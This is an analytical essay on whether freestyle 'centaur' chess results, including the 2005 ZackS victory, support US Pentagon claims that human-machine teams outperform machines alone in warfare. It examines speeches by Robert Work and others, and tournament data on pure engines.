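# Whether the freestyle chess analogy transfers to combat

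## What is freestyle chess, and why did it interest the Pentagon?

In freestyle chess, a side can be any mix of people, computer programs and databases of old games. It developed online in 2004 and 2005, when the best programs were roughly as strong as the best human players. Two amateurs with three computers won one early tournament, ahead of grandmasters. Ten years later Pentagon leaders were citing that result as evidence that people and machines together would beat either alone in war.

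### How an engine picks a move

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves by search and evaluation. To search, the engine works forward from the position on the board, taking each legal move, then each legal reply, then each answer to that reply, to build a branching tree of continuations. It cannot follow the tree to the end of the game because there are too many branches. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, puts the number of possible games at a 1 followed by 120 zeros.

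The engine stops at some depth and gives each position it has reached a score, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how language models judge chess positions, the score combines material (the pieces each side still has), king safety, piece activity, pawn structure and other features. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming that each side will pick the move that is best for itself. Suppose a move wins a pawn, worth +100, but one reply wins a knight, worth about three pawns. The opponent will choose that reply, so the move scores about −200 and the engine picks another move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. Once the engine has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already evaluated, it can skip the other replies to that move.

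Whatever lies beyond the depth limit affects the choice only through the evaluation, and for a long time the evaluation was the cruder half of the program. Kasparov describes a machine that adds up the values of the pieces, analyses a few billion moves and adds them up again. Long-range planning was therefore the obvious thing for a human partner to supply. (Engines have changed since. Stockfish, the leading engine today, now evaluates positions with a neural network and no hand-written rules at all, as *Beyond Accuracy* notes.)

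Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which are meaningful only relative to each other. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. In the conversion table of the international federation, FIDE (2023), the stronger player has an expected score of 0.76 per game with a gap of 200 points and 0.92 with a gap of 400. Above 735 points, the table rounds the expected score up to 1.

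### From Deep Blue to León

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue in a match in 1996. IBM doubled the machine's processing power, and in May 1997 Kasparov lost the rematch by 3½ points to 2½, the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. The gap was narrow, and in 2003 Kasparov was still drawing matches against commercial programs. He thinks such duels were worth watching only between 1994 and 2004, because the machines were too weak before then and too strong afterward.

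Kasparov concluded from these years that computers are good at the things people are bad at, and vice versa, which suggested a partnership. In a new format he called advanced chess, each player may consult an engine during the game but still decides the move. Kasparov played the first match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had an hour per game and a PC running the engine Fritz 5. For two of the six games, they could also search a database of about a million old games.

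A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, with no computers. At León they drew 3–3, with two wins each and two draws, according to Hartston's newspaper column *Chess* (1998). Kasparov's explanation is that he had been better at calculating tactics, the short forcing sequences in which one slip loses a piece, and now Topalov had a machine to calculate them for him. Because the computers helped prevent blunders, both players could concentrate on strategy. Kasparov felt that this made human creativity count for more, even though the players had little time to consult the computers and the games were far from perfect.

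This story may well be right, but it rests on very few games. Suppose Kasparov's true edge over Topalov was 100 Elo points. FIDE's table then gives him an expected score of 0.64 per game, or 3.84 points from six games. He scored 3, less than a point below what he should have expected if the computers had made no difference. His 4–0 win in the earlier match looks more unusual, since on the same assumption he should have scored about two and a half. The time limits also differed, with 25 minutes a side in that match and an hour at León.

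The León match could not show whether Kasparov with Fritz was any stronger than Fritz alone, because both sides had a person and an engine, and no engine played by itself. At most, it suggests that a shared engine narrows the gap between two people.

Kasparov won a five-minute play-off game in which neither player used a computer. That win is presumably why ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* says Kasparov beat Topalov in the event. Polhill's newspaper column *Chess* (1998) called the play-off the only decent chess of the event and the rest "an utterly futile exercise". Kasparov then fell out with the organisers and dropped the experiment. Viswanathan Anand, a later world champion, won the next three events at León and lost the fourth to Vladimir Kramnik, after which the tournament went back to play without computers.

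### The freestyle rules

Advanced chess was a match between two grandmasters with equivalent equipment. Freestyle chess dropped both restrictions. The first freestyle event was a blitz tournament on the Playchess server in August 2004, with seven minutes a side plus two seconds a move. Its organisers, Althofer and Klaustermeyer (2004), said in *Freestyle Blitz Tournament August 7* that they would take "anything that plays chess", whether a person, a program, or a group of either or both. They banned network tricks such as stealing time from an opponent's clock, but little else.

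A larger series followed in 2005, with a $20,000 prize fund from the PAL Group, the Emirati company behind the chess computer Hydra. ChessBase's announcement, *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005), said there were no restrictions, so entrants could use any engine, consult books on openings, or telephone a former world champion. Anyone could enter the qualifier. The top ten joined grandmasters and invited computer teams in a main tournament, and the best eight from there played four-game knock-out matches. From the main tournament onwards, each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. In a sixty-move game, that gave the people 75 minutes, or a little over a minute per move, to confer, run their engines and decide. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study of the games, counts eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

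The results are more useful as evidence than León's, mainly because an engine could enter with nobody choosing its moves. Teams and pure engines (engines that play without human intervention during the game) therefore met in the same event, under the same clock. But it can be hard to tell which entries were which. Althofer and Klaustermeyer required a human team leader even for an entry that was only a program, and they let every team keep its make-up secret. They asked for reports afterwards, but sending one was voluntary. The results table for that first event therefore doesn't show how much any person had to do with an entry's moves.

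Players call a mixed team a centaur, after the half-man, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Here the word means a team of one or more humans and one or more machines in which a human makes the final choice. Writers often credit Kasparov with the word, but nobody seems to have found evidence for this. *centaur / reverse centaur* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to a mailing list on American dialect, traces it to an internet discussion of December 2001. One player used "Centaur/Advanced chess" as if readers would know it, another asked what it meant, and a third explained the myth. By 2003 ChessBase had a "Centaur Room" on its site for people who wanted to team up with their computers.

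"Freestyle chess" now has a second meaning, which will mislead anyone who searches for the term. According to World Chess' *What Is Freestyle Chess?*, it also refers to Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order and engines are forbidden. A current series of top-level tournaments called Freestyle Chess uses these shuffled positions and is unrelated to centaurs.

### The Third Offset

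The Third Offset was a US defence strategy, announced in 2014, to regain a military edge over China and Russia, chiefly through artificial intelligence and autonomy. The first two offsets had used American technology to counter the Soviet advantage in numbers, with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided munitions from the 1970s. By 2015 the second advantage was shrinking. That December, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, told a Washington think tank that at least two large states were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). He said American forces would have to break into a distant theatre against missile fire as dense and accurate as their own, then fight an equally well-armed enemy there, all under cyber and electronic attack. The Third Offset had five building blocks: learning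 machines, human-machine collaboration, assisted human operations (wearable electronics, for instance), human-machine combat teaming, and semi-autonomous weapons hardened against electronic and cyber attack. Human-machine collaboration means machines that help a person decide, such as the F-35 pilot's helmet, which gathers information from all round the aircraft into one display. Human-machine combat teaming means people and unmanned vehicles operating together, as the Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.

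The chess story illustrated collaboration, with an engine advising and a person making the moves. Nothing in a chess game corresponds to combat teaming, such as a helicopter crew flying alongside a drone, so even a perfect chess result would be no evidence that such teaming works.

Even so, the chess example had an understandable appeal, because people, machines and combinations of the two had already competed and the results were public. The Pentagon's strategy was still mostly a set of hypotheses, and Work described it that way. He expected the next budget to put some $12 billion to $15 billion into war games, experiments and demonstrations to find out whether its five components were sound.

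### Three claims in one story

The story of the two amateurs can support three different claims, which are easy to conflate because a single tournament seems to prove them all.

The weakest claim is that a person with a machine beats the same person without one. This is called augmentation, and it does not require the team to beat the machine working alone. A stronger claim is that the team does beat the machine working alone. When a team outperforms the better of its two members, the result is called synergy, which is what people usually mean when they say that humans and machines together outperform either.

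Elo ratings show the difference between outperforming a human alone and outperforming a machine alone. Suppose a hypothetical player rated 2000 and an engine rated 2800 play together at 2700. By FIDE's table, the team would score 0.99 against the player alone but 0.36 against the engine alone. The team is 700 points stronger than the player but 100 points weaker than the engine, so if only winning matters, the engine should play without the human. If the team instead plays at 2900, its score against the player hardly changes, but it scores 0.64 against the engine, so including the human improves the result. Any case for a human decision-maker based on performance therefore has to show that the team outperforms the machine alone, and that margin may be small.

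The remaining claim, about process, is that how well the partners work together matters more than how strong each of them is. It comes from Kasparov, who concluded from the 2005 tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The comparison with the strong computer repeats the synergy claim. Only the comparison with the strong human is about process, and it can be true when the synergy claim is false. Suppose every team in a tournament plays somewhat below the level of its own engine because the people keep interfering. Process would still decide the ranking, and the best-organised team, perhaps the one that interferes least, would finish first.

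A defence ministry would act differently depending on which claim it believed. If only augmentation holds, it should give its officers the software, and may then have to consider what role the officers still have. If synergy holds, it has a reason to leave the final choice with the officer. If the process claim holds, it should spend on training and procedures before buying bigger computers or recruiting more gifted people, but only for as long as officers and software will work as a team.

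## What did Pentagon leaders say the chess result showed?

Robert Work told the chess story at least three times in 2015, and his conclusion changed between tellings. In April he said that a human with a machine always beats either one alone. By November he was describing a single tournament, mostly to argue that machines should help people decide. Jason Matheny, who ran the research agency for US intelligence, went further than Work, and the think-tank analyst Paul Scharre applied the result directly to combat.

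### Work's three tellings

Work first told the story at the Army War College, crediting it to the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*. He said people had once believed that a machine without human intuition could never beat a person at chess, but machines now consistently beat grandmasters. Cowen had found, he said, that a man and a machine together "always beats the machine and always beats the man". The official transcript, the Department of Defense's *Army War College Strategy Conference*, calls the game "three-play chess", almost certainly a mishearing of "freestyle". Work predicted that the Third Offset would revolve around "three-play combat", and that the people who fight on land, at sea and in the air would each work out their own rules for it. He called all this a hypothesis, but the word "always" makes it a claim that the team outperforms both the human and the machine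 in every case.

He was more careful at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California that November. He said Deep Blue's win in 1997 had seemed a big deal, but a bigger one came in 2005, when two amateurs with three PCs won a $20,000 tournament "against a field of supercomputers and grandmasters". He concluded, in the transcript published as the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, that the Pentagon would use machines to "help humans make better decisions faster". This requires only that machines improve human decisions, which could be true even if the computer alone would do better than the general and the computer together.

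In the same passage, though, Work complained of an "artificial intelligence (AI) bias" among his colleagues. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* interpreted this as a preference for using unmanned systems to replace people rather than assist them. Arguing against replacement on performance grounds requires synergy, so the tournament had to support a stronger claim than the one Work stated.

His phrase about the field also omits that strong grandmasters in the tournament were themselves working with several computers at once, as Kasparov described in the 2010 essay that made the event famous. Beating them is evidence about how to organise a human-machine team, but much weaker evidence that such a team beats a machine.

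Work gave the third telling in December at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank he had once led. After describing the two amateurs, he added a garbled sentence in which Kasparov combines a person's strategic analysis with "the tactical acuity of a computer". Kasparov did not play in the tournament, but the wording is close to that of his essay, in which human strategic guidance combined with the same "tactical acuity" overwhelms the opposition.

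Kasparov wrote that about an earlier stage of the event, when a strong player with a weak laptop outmatched the supercomputer Hydra. He attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into a position, which made up for knowing less about chess than their opponents. Work treated the two cases as one, but they would lead a defence ministry to look for different officers. The strong player resembles a commander with better strategic judgment than the machine, while the amateurs resemble skilled software operators who may understand war less well than the people they defeat. Work left Kasparov's own lesson, that a better process can beat a stronger player, out of the speech.

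### Matheny and Scharre

Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). According to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation*, he said at the 2015 Defense One Summit that "a mediocre human player with a mediocre chess computer" can beat any grandmaster and any top chess computer.

The part about grandmasters was close to true by then, because the mediocre computer would have needed little human help to beat them. Five years earlier, Kasparov had written that a $50 home program would crush most grandmasters. The part about top computers requires far more than ordinary synergy. For synergy, the human only has to add something to the team's own machine, but here the human has to make up the whole gap between that machine and the best one. If the gap were 200 Elo points, the mediocre computer alone would score 0.24 per game against the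 top one by FIDE's table, and the human would have to add 200 points just to bring the team level. Because Matheny said "any", this would also have to hold against every top machine, which no single tournament could establish. He wanted to use the idea for something more modest, which was to find the best way of pairing intelligence analysts with machines.

Scharre ran a CNAS programme on future warfare that Work had founded. Two days after the Reagan speech, Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, called what Work had described "centaur warfighting". He wrote that the best chess players in the world were teams of people and machines, rather than either alone, and that "they will be the best in combat as well". His claim was about chess in 2015, so whether it was true depends on how much engines had improved in the ten years since the amateurs won. He also gave no reason in the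 note for expecting combat to follow chess. He came closer to giving one in his interview with Breaking Defense, where he spoke of combining the precision and reliability of machines with the robustness and flexibility of people.

Chess illustrates collaboration, but the title of Scharre's note applies it to combat teaming, a small example of a wider confusion. Tom Greco, head of intelligence at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, did the same when he told Breaking Defense that an Army conference had discussed centaur chess as a way to think about a helicopter pilot who must direct several autonomous aircraft while flying his own. That pilot's main problem is divided attention, whereas a centaur player has only one board to watch.

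### The argument in steps

None of the three men set the argument out in full. Put together from what they said, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine can beat the best human player, as Deep Blue did in 1997. (Chess is the evidence.)
2. A human and a machine together can beat both the best humans and the best machines, as the two amateurs did in 2005. (Chess is the evidence.)
3. They win because each does what the other does badly: the machine calculates and the human plans. (Chess is partial evidence. The result is compatible with this explanation and with others.)
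4. War resembles chess in whatever makes the human worth having, so the same combination will win there. (Chess is only an illustration.)
5. American forces have better people for this than their rivals, who will tend to hand everything to machines. (Chess has no bearing.)

Conclusion: American forces should use machines to help people decide, except where there is no time, and will gain an advantage by doing so.

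Step 2 depends on what happened in 2005. Step 4 holds only if a missile battle is like chess in the relevant way, and even a thousand freestyle tournaments, all won by centaurs, could not show that.

Work came closest to defending step 4 in the April speech. He called chess an interactive duel, and elsewhere, citing the military theorist Clausewitz, he called war a two-sided duel and an interactive clash of wills. But he brought up chess as a duel in which people had wrongly believed human intuition was indispensable. If war is the same kind of contest, the resemblance supports step 1 at least as well as step 4.

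### Reasons that do not come from chess

The speeches also give reasons for step 4 that don't depend on the chess result. At the Reagan forum, Work said that automated systems use algorithms based on old data, whereas American forces would face "a thinking adversary that is changing strategies all the time". An enemy who changes his methods makes the data out of date, and a person can notice this and respond. Experiments would be needed to test whether people cope better with such an enemy. Deep Blue beat an opponent who could also think and change plans, so chess is poor support for this argument.

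Work's own examples also weaken the point about old data, because neither looks much like a person compensating for an algorithm that can't adapt to a clever enemy. At CNAS, Work described a jamming aircraft that meets an unfamiliar radar signal. In the past the crew flew home, and engineers devised a countermeasure some time later. Under two Pentagon research programmes, learning machines would devise it during the mission. He also imagined seven missiles attacking a group of ships. One flies high, watches the defences and reports anything new to a learning machine, which suggests a response. The mission commander then adjusts the next seven missiles. The machine does all the adapting in the first example, while in the second it works out what to change and the commander makes the change.

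Work's favourite example of collaboration was the F-35 fighter and its helmet display. He was "absolutely confident" that the aircraft would be a war-winner, even though it cannot out-turn the older F-16. This is a case for augmentation, because it compares pilots who have the display with pilots who lack it. There was no pilotless F-35 to compare them with. After the forum, according to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that Paul Kaminski, whom he considered an authority on the subject, expected a long wait for an unmanned fighter. Until then, a pilot could assign tasks to four unmanned wingmen. That is a good reason to keep the pilot, but only until an unmanned fighter is built.

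Work reasoned that authoritarian regimes, which see people as the weak link, will naturally choose full automation, while Americans who grew up with both democracy and digital technology would make better partners for machines. He noted that the Soviet Union had planned to fully automate its network for finding targets and striking them with guided weapons, and that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, had recently predicted robotic units that would fight on their own. If rivals copied the American approach, they would have to give junior officers more initiative, and Work thought the effect on their armed forces might be welcome.

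He may have been right about what such regimes would do, but it does not follow that they would be making a mistake. A state that removes the person from the system gives up an advantage if the person improves the system, but gains one if the person only slows it down. The hypothesis therefore depends on the synergy claim and cannot be a reason to believe it.

*Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (Brookings Institution, 2016), the transcript of a talk Work gave a year later, offers better support. Work said that American pilots coming off a mission used chat rooms to tell the next crews what had surprised them, what they had tried and what to try instead. In this example, people do the adapting and the network makes it quicker, but there is no machine trying to do the same job.

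Work also had a historical argument for the process claim, which is probably stronger than the chess one because it draws on a real war. Between the world wars, all the great powers had access to tanks, aircraft and radios, but they organised them differently. In 1940, as Breaking Defense noted, France had more tanks than Germany and better-armoured ones, but it had not planned to use them for rapid manoeuvre or equipped them with radios. Germany had the better method and won. But people made the decisions in both armies, so the example doesn't show whether to keep a person in charge of a machine that can decide for itself.

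Matheny said in The Cipher Brief's *IARPA Director on Forecasting* that the best teams in IARPA's forecasting competitions combined humans and machines. This is a more direct test than chess, because forecasting world events is much closer to what an intelligence analyst does.

### What Work left to machines

Work accepted that some decisions should be left to machines. At the Reagan forum he listed cyber attacks, electronic warfare, attacks on satellites and missiles arriving at Mach 6 as cases where a learning machine must respond at once. At CNAS he cited Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire if the rocket will hit empty ground. At Brookings he added the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, which has had an automatic setting since 1986. He said a crew cannot track sixty missiles at two or three times the speed of sound by writing on a glass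 board, so it switches the system to automatic and trusts it.

The rule behind these cases, as he gave it to the Brookings Institution, was that the Pentagon would delegate authority only where machine speed is critical, and that a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force. But his account of an offensive autonomous weapon stretches the second part of that rule. He recalled an American air commander in the Pacific in the Second World War who told his pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on down the list. A human would give an autonomous weapon the same kind of list, and the weapon would pick its target from what it found. In freestyle chess, this is closer to a pure engine whose owner adjusted the settings before the game than to a centaur, in which the human makes the final choice.

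In the remaining cases, Work wanted commanders to listen to the machine's options and then use their own experience. He said this when asked about drivers who follow their satellite navigation into lakes, and added that if commanders were simply going to do what the machine told them, the military might as well "go automatic". This is sensible, but overriding the machine improves results only if the overrides do more good than harm, and Work offered no figures on how often they would.

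He was frank about how little anyone had proved. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had told him that it believed artificial intelligence and autonomy were at an inflection point but could not prove it. That belief was about the machines, though listeners could easily take it for a belief that human-machine teams would win. A sudden rise in the machines' power is at least as good an argument for leaving humans out as for teaming them with machines.

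Work expected to spend billions on wargames and demonstrations, which were supposed to settle such matters. At the Reagan forum he promised "a voyage of discovery" in which people would be free to say that an assumption was faulty. The last questioner asked how this could work when exercises are partly meant to train the forces taking part, so organisers refloat the fleet if the enemy sinks it. Work answered with the example of the US Navy between the wars. Its carrier crews experimented constantly and were ready for the Battle of Midway six months into the war. Its submariners had assumed that they would never attack merchant shipping without restriction, and they needed two years to fix the problems with their torpedoes and commanders. The example is a good argument for holding experiments, but Work did not say how he would make sure that the opposing side was allowed to win.

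### The reception in *War on the Rocks*

Two articles in the online defence magazine *War on the Rocks* discussed Work's plan, and neither disputed the chess result. Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, wrote the first, *Man, the Machine, and War*. He described centaur chess as a division of labour in which the machine searches by brute force and the human judges the results. He traced the idea to the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. Under Licklider's proposal, people would set the goals and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work. One use he had in mind was planning a battle.

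Elkus ruled out full automation because replacing people to make work easier often creates unintended problems. But he had doubts about whether the Pentagon could build good human-machine teams. Operators have cognitive limits, and the software of the time was narrow and brittle. Bureaucratic inertia might stop the effort, and rivals could respond in kind, since most of the technology was commercial. His most interesting worry was that somebody would have to express existing military doctrine and practice in a form a computer can process, or the human half of the team would be lost. A chess player doesn't have this problem because the player and the engine already share a complete description of the board and the rules.

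*The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, December 2015) described how strategists had come to rely on games. During the Cold War, policymakers wanted to understand how leaders would decide in a crisis with the Soviet Union. Nobody could study that directly, so researchers used games such as chess as a substitute. The Pentagon of 2015 was in much the same position. It had chess tournament results to learn from, but no great-power war fought with intelligent machines.

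Nobody seems to have replied to Elkus directly. The other article, *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?* in War on the Rocks, was Robert Haddick's response to Work's CNAS speech. Haddick, of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, accepted that human adaptability might well beat machine speed, but objected that Work had announced the answer before running the test. He also noticed the tension between assuming that machines cannot adapt and building learning machines that improve with experience. He proposed that the Pentagon build a high-quality, all-machine combat unit and test it against a human-machine team. This would be the military equivalent of letting a chess engine without a human partner enter a freestyle tournament, a comparison necessary for testing the synergy claim.

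### Who else told the story

Contractors were telling the chess story before Work was. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data-analysis company with military and intelligence customers, used it in a 2012 talk, transcribed in HopEnglish's *The Rise of Human-Computer Cooperation*. He followed Kasparov's account closely, including the amateurs' skill at coaching their machines, and summed it up as "average men, average machines beating the best man, the best machine". Work may have absorbed some of this. At the Reagan forum he praised Palantir for preferring software that presents data to a human decision-maker over automated solutions. Palantir sold that kind of software, so Sankar had a commercial as well as an intellectual interest in the story's moral.

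By 2018 the claim was being made without the tournament as evidence. At a Washington panel that September, Rob High of IBM argued that a team of human and machine will consistently defeat machines alone, according to the National Archives' *IARPA Director, Leading Program Scientists Tout "Human Machine Team* (2018). The Archives' summary credits IBM's Watson system with proving this, after showing that machines could beat people at chess. But IBM's chess machine was Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov without a human partner.

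In *Weak Human, Strong Force*, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) returned to Kasparov's version of the chess result. The title plays on his formula about a weak human with a better process. They argued that his experiments have important implications for the military's use of AI. Kasparov promoted the article, quoting its prediction that the force that best uses algorithms to assist human decisions will win future conflicts, whatever its computing power.

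A year later, two philosophers argued the reverse. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predicted that future teams will more often have a machine for a head and humans for a body. They also drew on chess, which machines learned to play very well while still struggling to climb stairs or find a coffee cup in an office. If thinking is what machines do best, an army will find it easier to automate the commander than the infantryman. They expect competition to push armies this way, because a force that leaves too many decisions to people may lose to one that does not.

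The chess analogy remained in use after Sparrow and Henschke challenged it. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, which cites them, still points to chess as a game that humans and machines play better together than either could alone. On the Pentagon's conclusion, Ryseff (2024) reported in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that many top American commanders expected mastery of such teams to give an essential advantage. It is unclear whether officials were still using the chess story to argue for that conclusion in 2025 and 2026.

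## Did teams of humans and engines really beat engines alone?

Teams of humans and engines beat engines alone in most of the tournaments that allow a comparison, but the margin was modest and engines alone sometimes came first. The 2005 event is some of the weaker evidence, because the two amateurs who won it played their deciding matches against other human-engine teams. It is better evidence about how to work with an engine than about whether adding a human improves the engine's results.

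### How two amateurs won in 2005

The winners, who entered as ZackS, were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen from New Hampshire. Cramton, a 28-year-old school sports coach, had a US rating of 1685. Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, was rated about 1390. The grandmasters they met had ratings about 850 to 1,200 points higher, so without computers the pair would have lost almost every game. Cramton and Stephen used three PCs, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

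They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For a typical move, it went like this:

1. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, either from their own experience of similar positions or because the engines agreed on them.
2. They divided the candidates, so that Stephen analysed some lines and Cramton others.
3. When either found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared what the different engines made of it.
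4. They weighed the engines' scores using what they knew of how each engine judged that type of position.

The last step took a lot of practice. In ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), Stephen says his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server.

Cramton also thought they were good at getting past the horizon effect, in which an engine misses a decisive move just beyond its search depth. A person can push that horizon back by playing a promising line forward on the analysis board and restarting the search from there. A game from a later tournament gives an idea of how much this helps. Black had a winning queen check but passed it over, because his engines scored it as roughly a draw. The check wins only through a rook sacrifice that pays off about ten moves later. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle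 2014*, reported that the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to suggest the check, and Stockfish needed three. With the next two moves for each side entered by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. (Arno Nickel is a correspondence-chess grandmaster who played in many freestyle events and represented their sponsor, so he knew the subject well and had some stake in it.)

Preparation mattered at least as much as analysis. In the final, ZackS met the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and drew the first two games. For the third they switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16, where White usually retreated a bishop, they played a pawn advance that he had found months earlier in a correspondence game. By then, because each move earned bonus time, they had two more minutes than they had started with, while Dobrov had used about six.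 They won that game and drew the fourth.

They also overrode their engines at least once in that game. On move 23, nearly every engine rated a quiet pawn move highest, but they moved their queen because they thought Dobrov would then have to put his own queen on a worse square before he could advance his central pawns.

The method worked less well in very complicated positions, when the team had too little time to reach a conclusion. In the quarter-final they came close to losing one game. In the next game they had the better position, argued about what to do, and lost the advantage.

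### What the 2005 result compared

Work's phrase "a field of supercomputers and grandmasters" fairly describes who entered but is misleading about whom ZackS had to beat. In the knock-out rounds they faced Jörg Blauert, an international master (the title below grandmaster), then the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, and in the final Dobrov. All three had computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Dobrov also had a human partner rated above 2600, and ZackS won the final 2½–1½. As at León, both sides combined humans with engines, so the result could not show that either was stronger than an engine alone.

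Work's $20,000 was the whole prize fund. The winners received $10,000.

Kasparov wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a weak laptop, but the two Hydra machines were eliminated on their overall scores in the eight-round main stage, before the knock-out matches, rather than in a match against such a player. The 16-processor version played without human help and came 24th with 3½ points. The 32-processor version had human help and came 16th with 4. Its team partly blamed the result on new software they had installed two days before the event. The half-point difference doesn't show how much the human helped, because the machines' hardware and software also differed.

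Dieb Fritz, a pure engine running on a four-processor server, did better than either. It finished sixth in the main stage and reached the quarter-finals, where it lost to Kosyrev, who was using a weaker computer. That match is closer to Kasparov's description than anything ChessBase reported about Hydra, and he may have merged the two.

ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) noted that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and concluded that this combination is much stronger than superior hardware alone. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on how many of the 43 starters were of each kind, which the article does not give. If most of the serious entrants were human-computer teams, most of the quarter-finalists would be too, even if the humans added nothing.

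Popular accounts have dropped these complications. *How To Become A Centaur* (Case, 2018) presents the tournament as a test of whether a centaur can beat a computer playing alone, and reports a clear yes. The results lean that way, since ZackS finished ahead of both machines that ChessBase described as playing unaided. But two machines are very few to generalise from, and one of them did rather well.

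### Kasparov's formula about process

The 2005 standings fit Kasparov's claim that weak humans with machines and a better process beat both a strong computer alone and strong humans with machines. ZackS, the team of weaker players, scored 6½ out of 8 in the main stage, three points more than the engine Hydra playing alone. It then beat three human-engine teams with titled players in a row.

Luck played some part in ZackS's win. Only one of the four games in the final had a winner, and if the two teams were equally strong, either could have won it. But ZackS also scored 12½ out of 15 in the qualifier and main stage, which is hard to explain by luck.

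ZackS's later results were respectable but not outstanding. After six tournaments, the freestyle rating list in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) ranked the team 33rd of 118, with a rating of 2616 from 65 games. The team led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, was rated 2740. By FIDE's table, ZackS would be expected to score about a third of the points against Rajlich's team. Cramton did reach the final of the eighth tournament under another name, as ChessBase reported.

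The formula's claim about strong humans held up better than the story of ZackS. Only two of about thirty titled players reached the final of the second tournament, and no grandmaster qualified for the final of the sixth. Nickel (2008), in *Freestyle*, attributed this to how the professionals used their computers. He wrote that checking for blunders was no longer enough and that most of them would not spend the time to learn more. Only three of the first seven winning entries included an international master or grandmaster, but he credited all seven with strong hardware, good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines. ZackS was one of the seven, so the team's three PCs were perhaps more powerful than the story implies.

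*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that compared players' results in ordinary tournaments with the same players' results as centaurs. The study found no correspondence between the two.

The best-supported lesson of freestyle chess is probably that process can outweigh chess strength. But "process" is slightly misleading, because Cramton and Stephen, though weak players, were experts in engine chess with experience from thousands of games. If a ministry gave its officers the pair's four steps in writing, the officers would have the procedure but not the experience that made it work.

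### Pure engines in the later tournaments

We can learn more about engines from the tournaments after 2005, because Nickel often recorded which entries had a person choosing the moves. The table shows the three events with the clearest figures.

| Tournament | Pure engines in the field | Pure engines among the finalists | Main-stage winner | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2005) | Unknown | 1 of 8 | ZackS, a centaur | ZackS |
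| Second (2006) | 24 of 146, plus 25 that switched | 4 of 8 | Vvarkey, a pure engine | Zor_champ, using Hydra |
| Sixth (2007) | About half of 112 | 5 of 10 | Mission Control, a pure engine | Rajlich's team |

In the second tournament, pure engines made up 16% of the field but took half the places in the final. Even if every entry that switched between engine-only and human-engine play counts as an engine, their share of the field rises only to a third. A programmer left a copy of Rybka to play by itself on an ordinary PC, and it clearly won the main stage with 7½ out of 8. In *Freestyle tournament*, Nickel (2006) suspected that a faster time control had helped the engines.

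It is unclear whether a centaur won that tournament. In his preview of the final, Nickel identified four of the eight finalists as centaurs. The eventual winner, Zor_champ, which ran Hydra, was not one of them, which leaves it among the pure engines. But two years later he listed the tournament's champion as a human player with correspondence chess experience. If Hydra chose the moves, a pure engine won one of these tournaments.

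Nickel reported that an engine player also tied for first place in the main stage of the third event. In the sixth, pure engines made up about half the field and half the qualifiers, much as one would expect if the humans made no difference. The labels are approximate. In *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) counted Dennis Breder as a centaur, although he had time to play only two games that way, and Nick Carlin's team, Flyingfatman, as an engine, although it switched to centaur play for the last three rounds.

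Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, won the main stage of the sixth tournament but came sixth in the final, behind five entries that Nickel described as centaurs or that had qualified as centaurs. In the first round of the final, Flyingfatman, playing White, steered it into a sharp opening and made a fairly new move that was not in its book. The engine kept playing quickly. Three moves later, Flyingfatman committed to an attack that relied on sacrificing a rook for a knight, too far ahead for the engine's search to find. By move 26 the search could reach the sacrifice, and Mission Control resigned.

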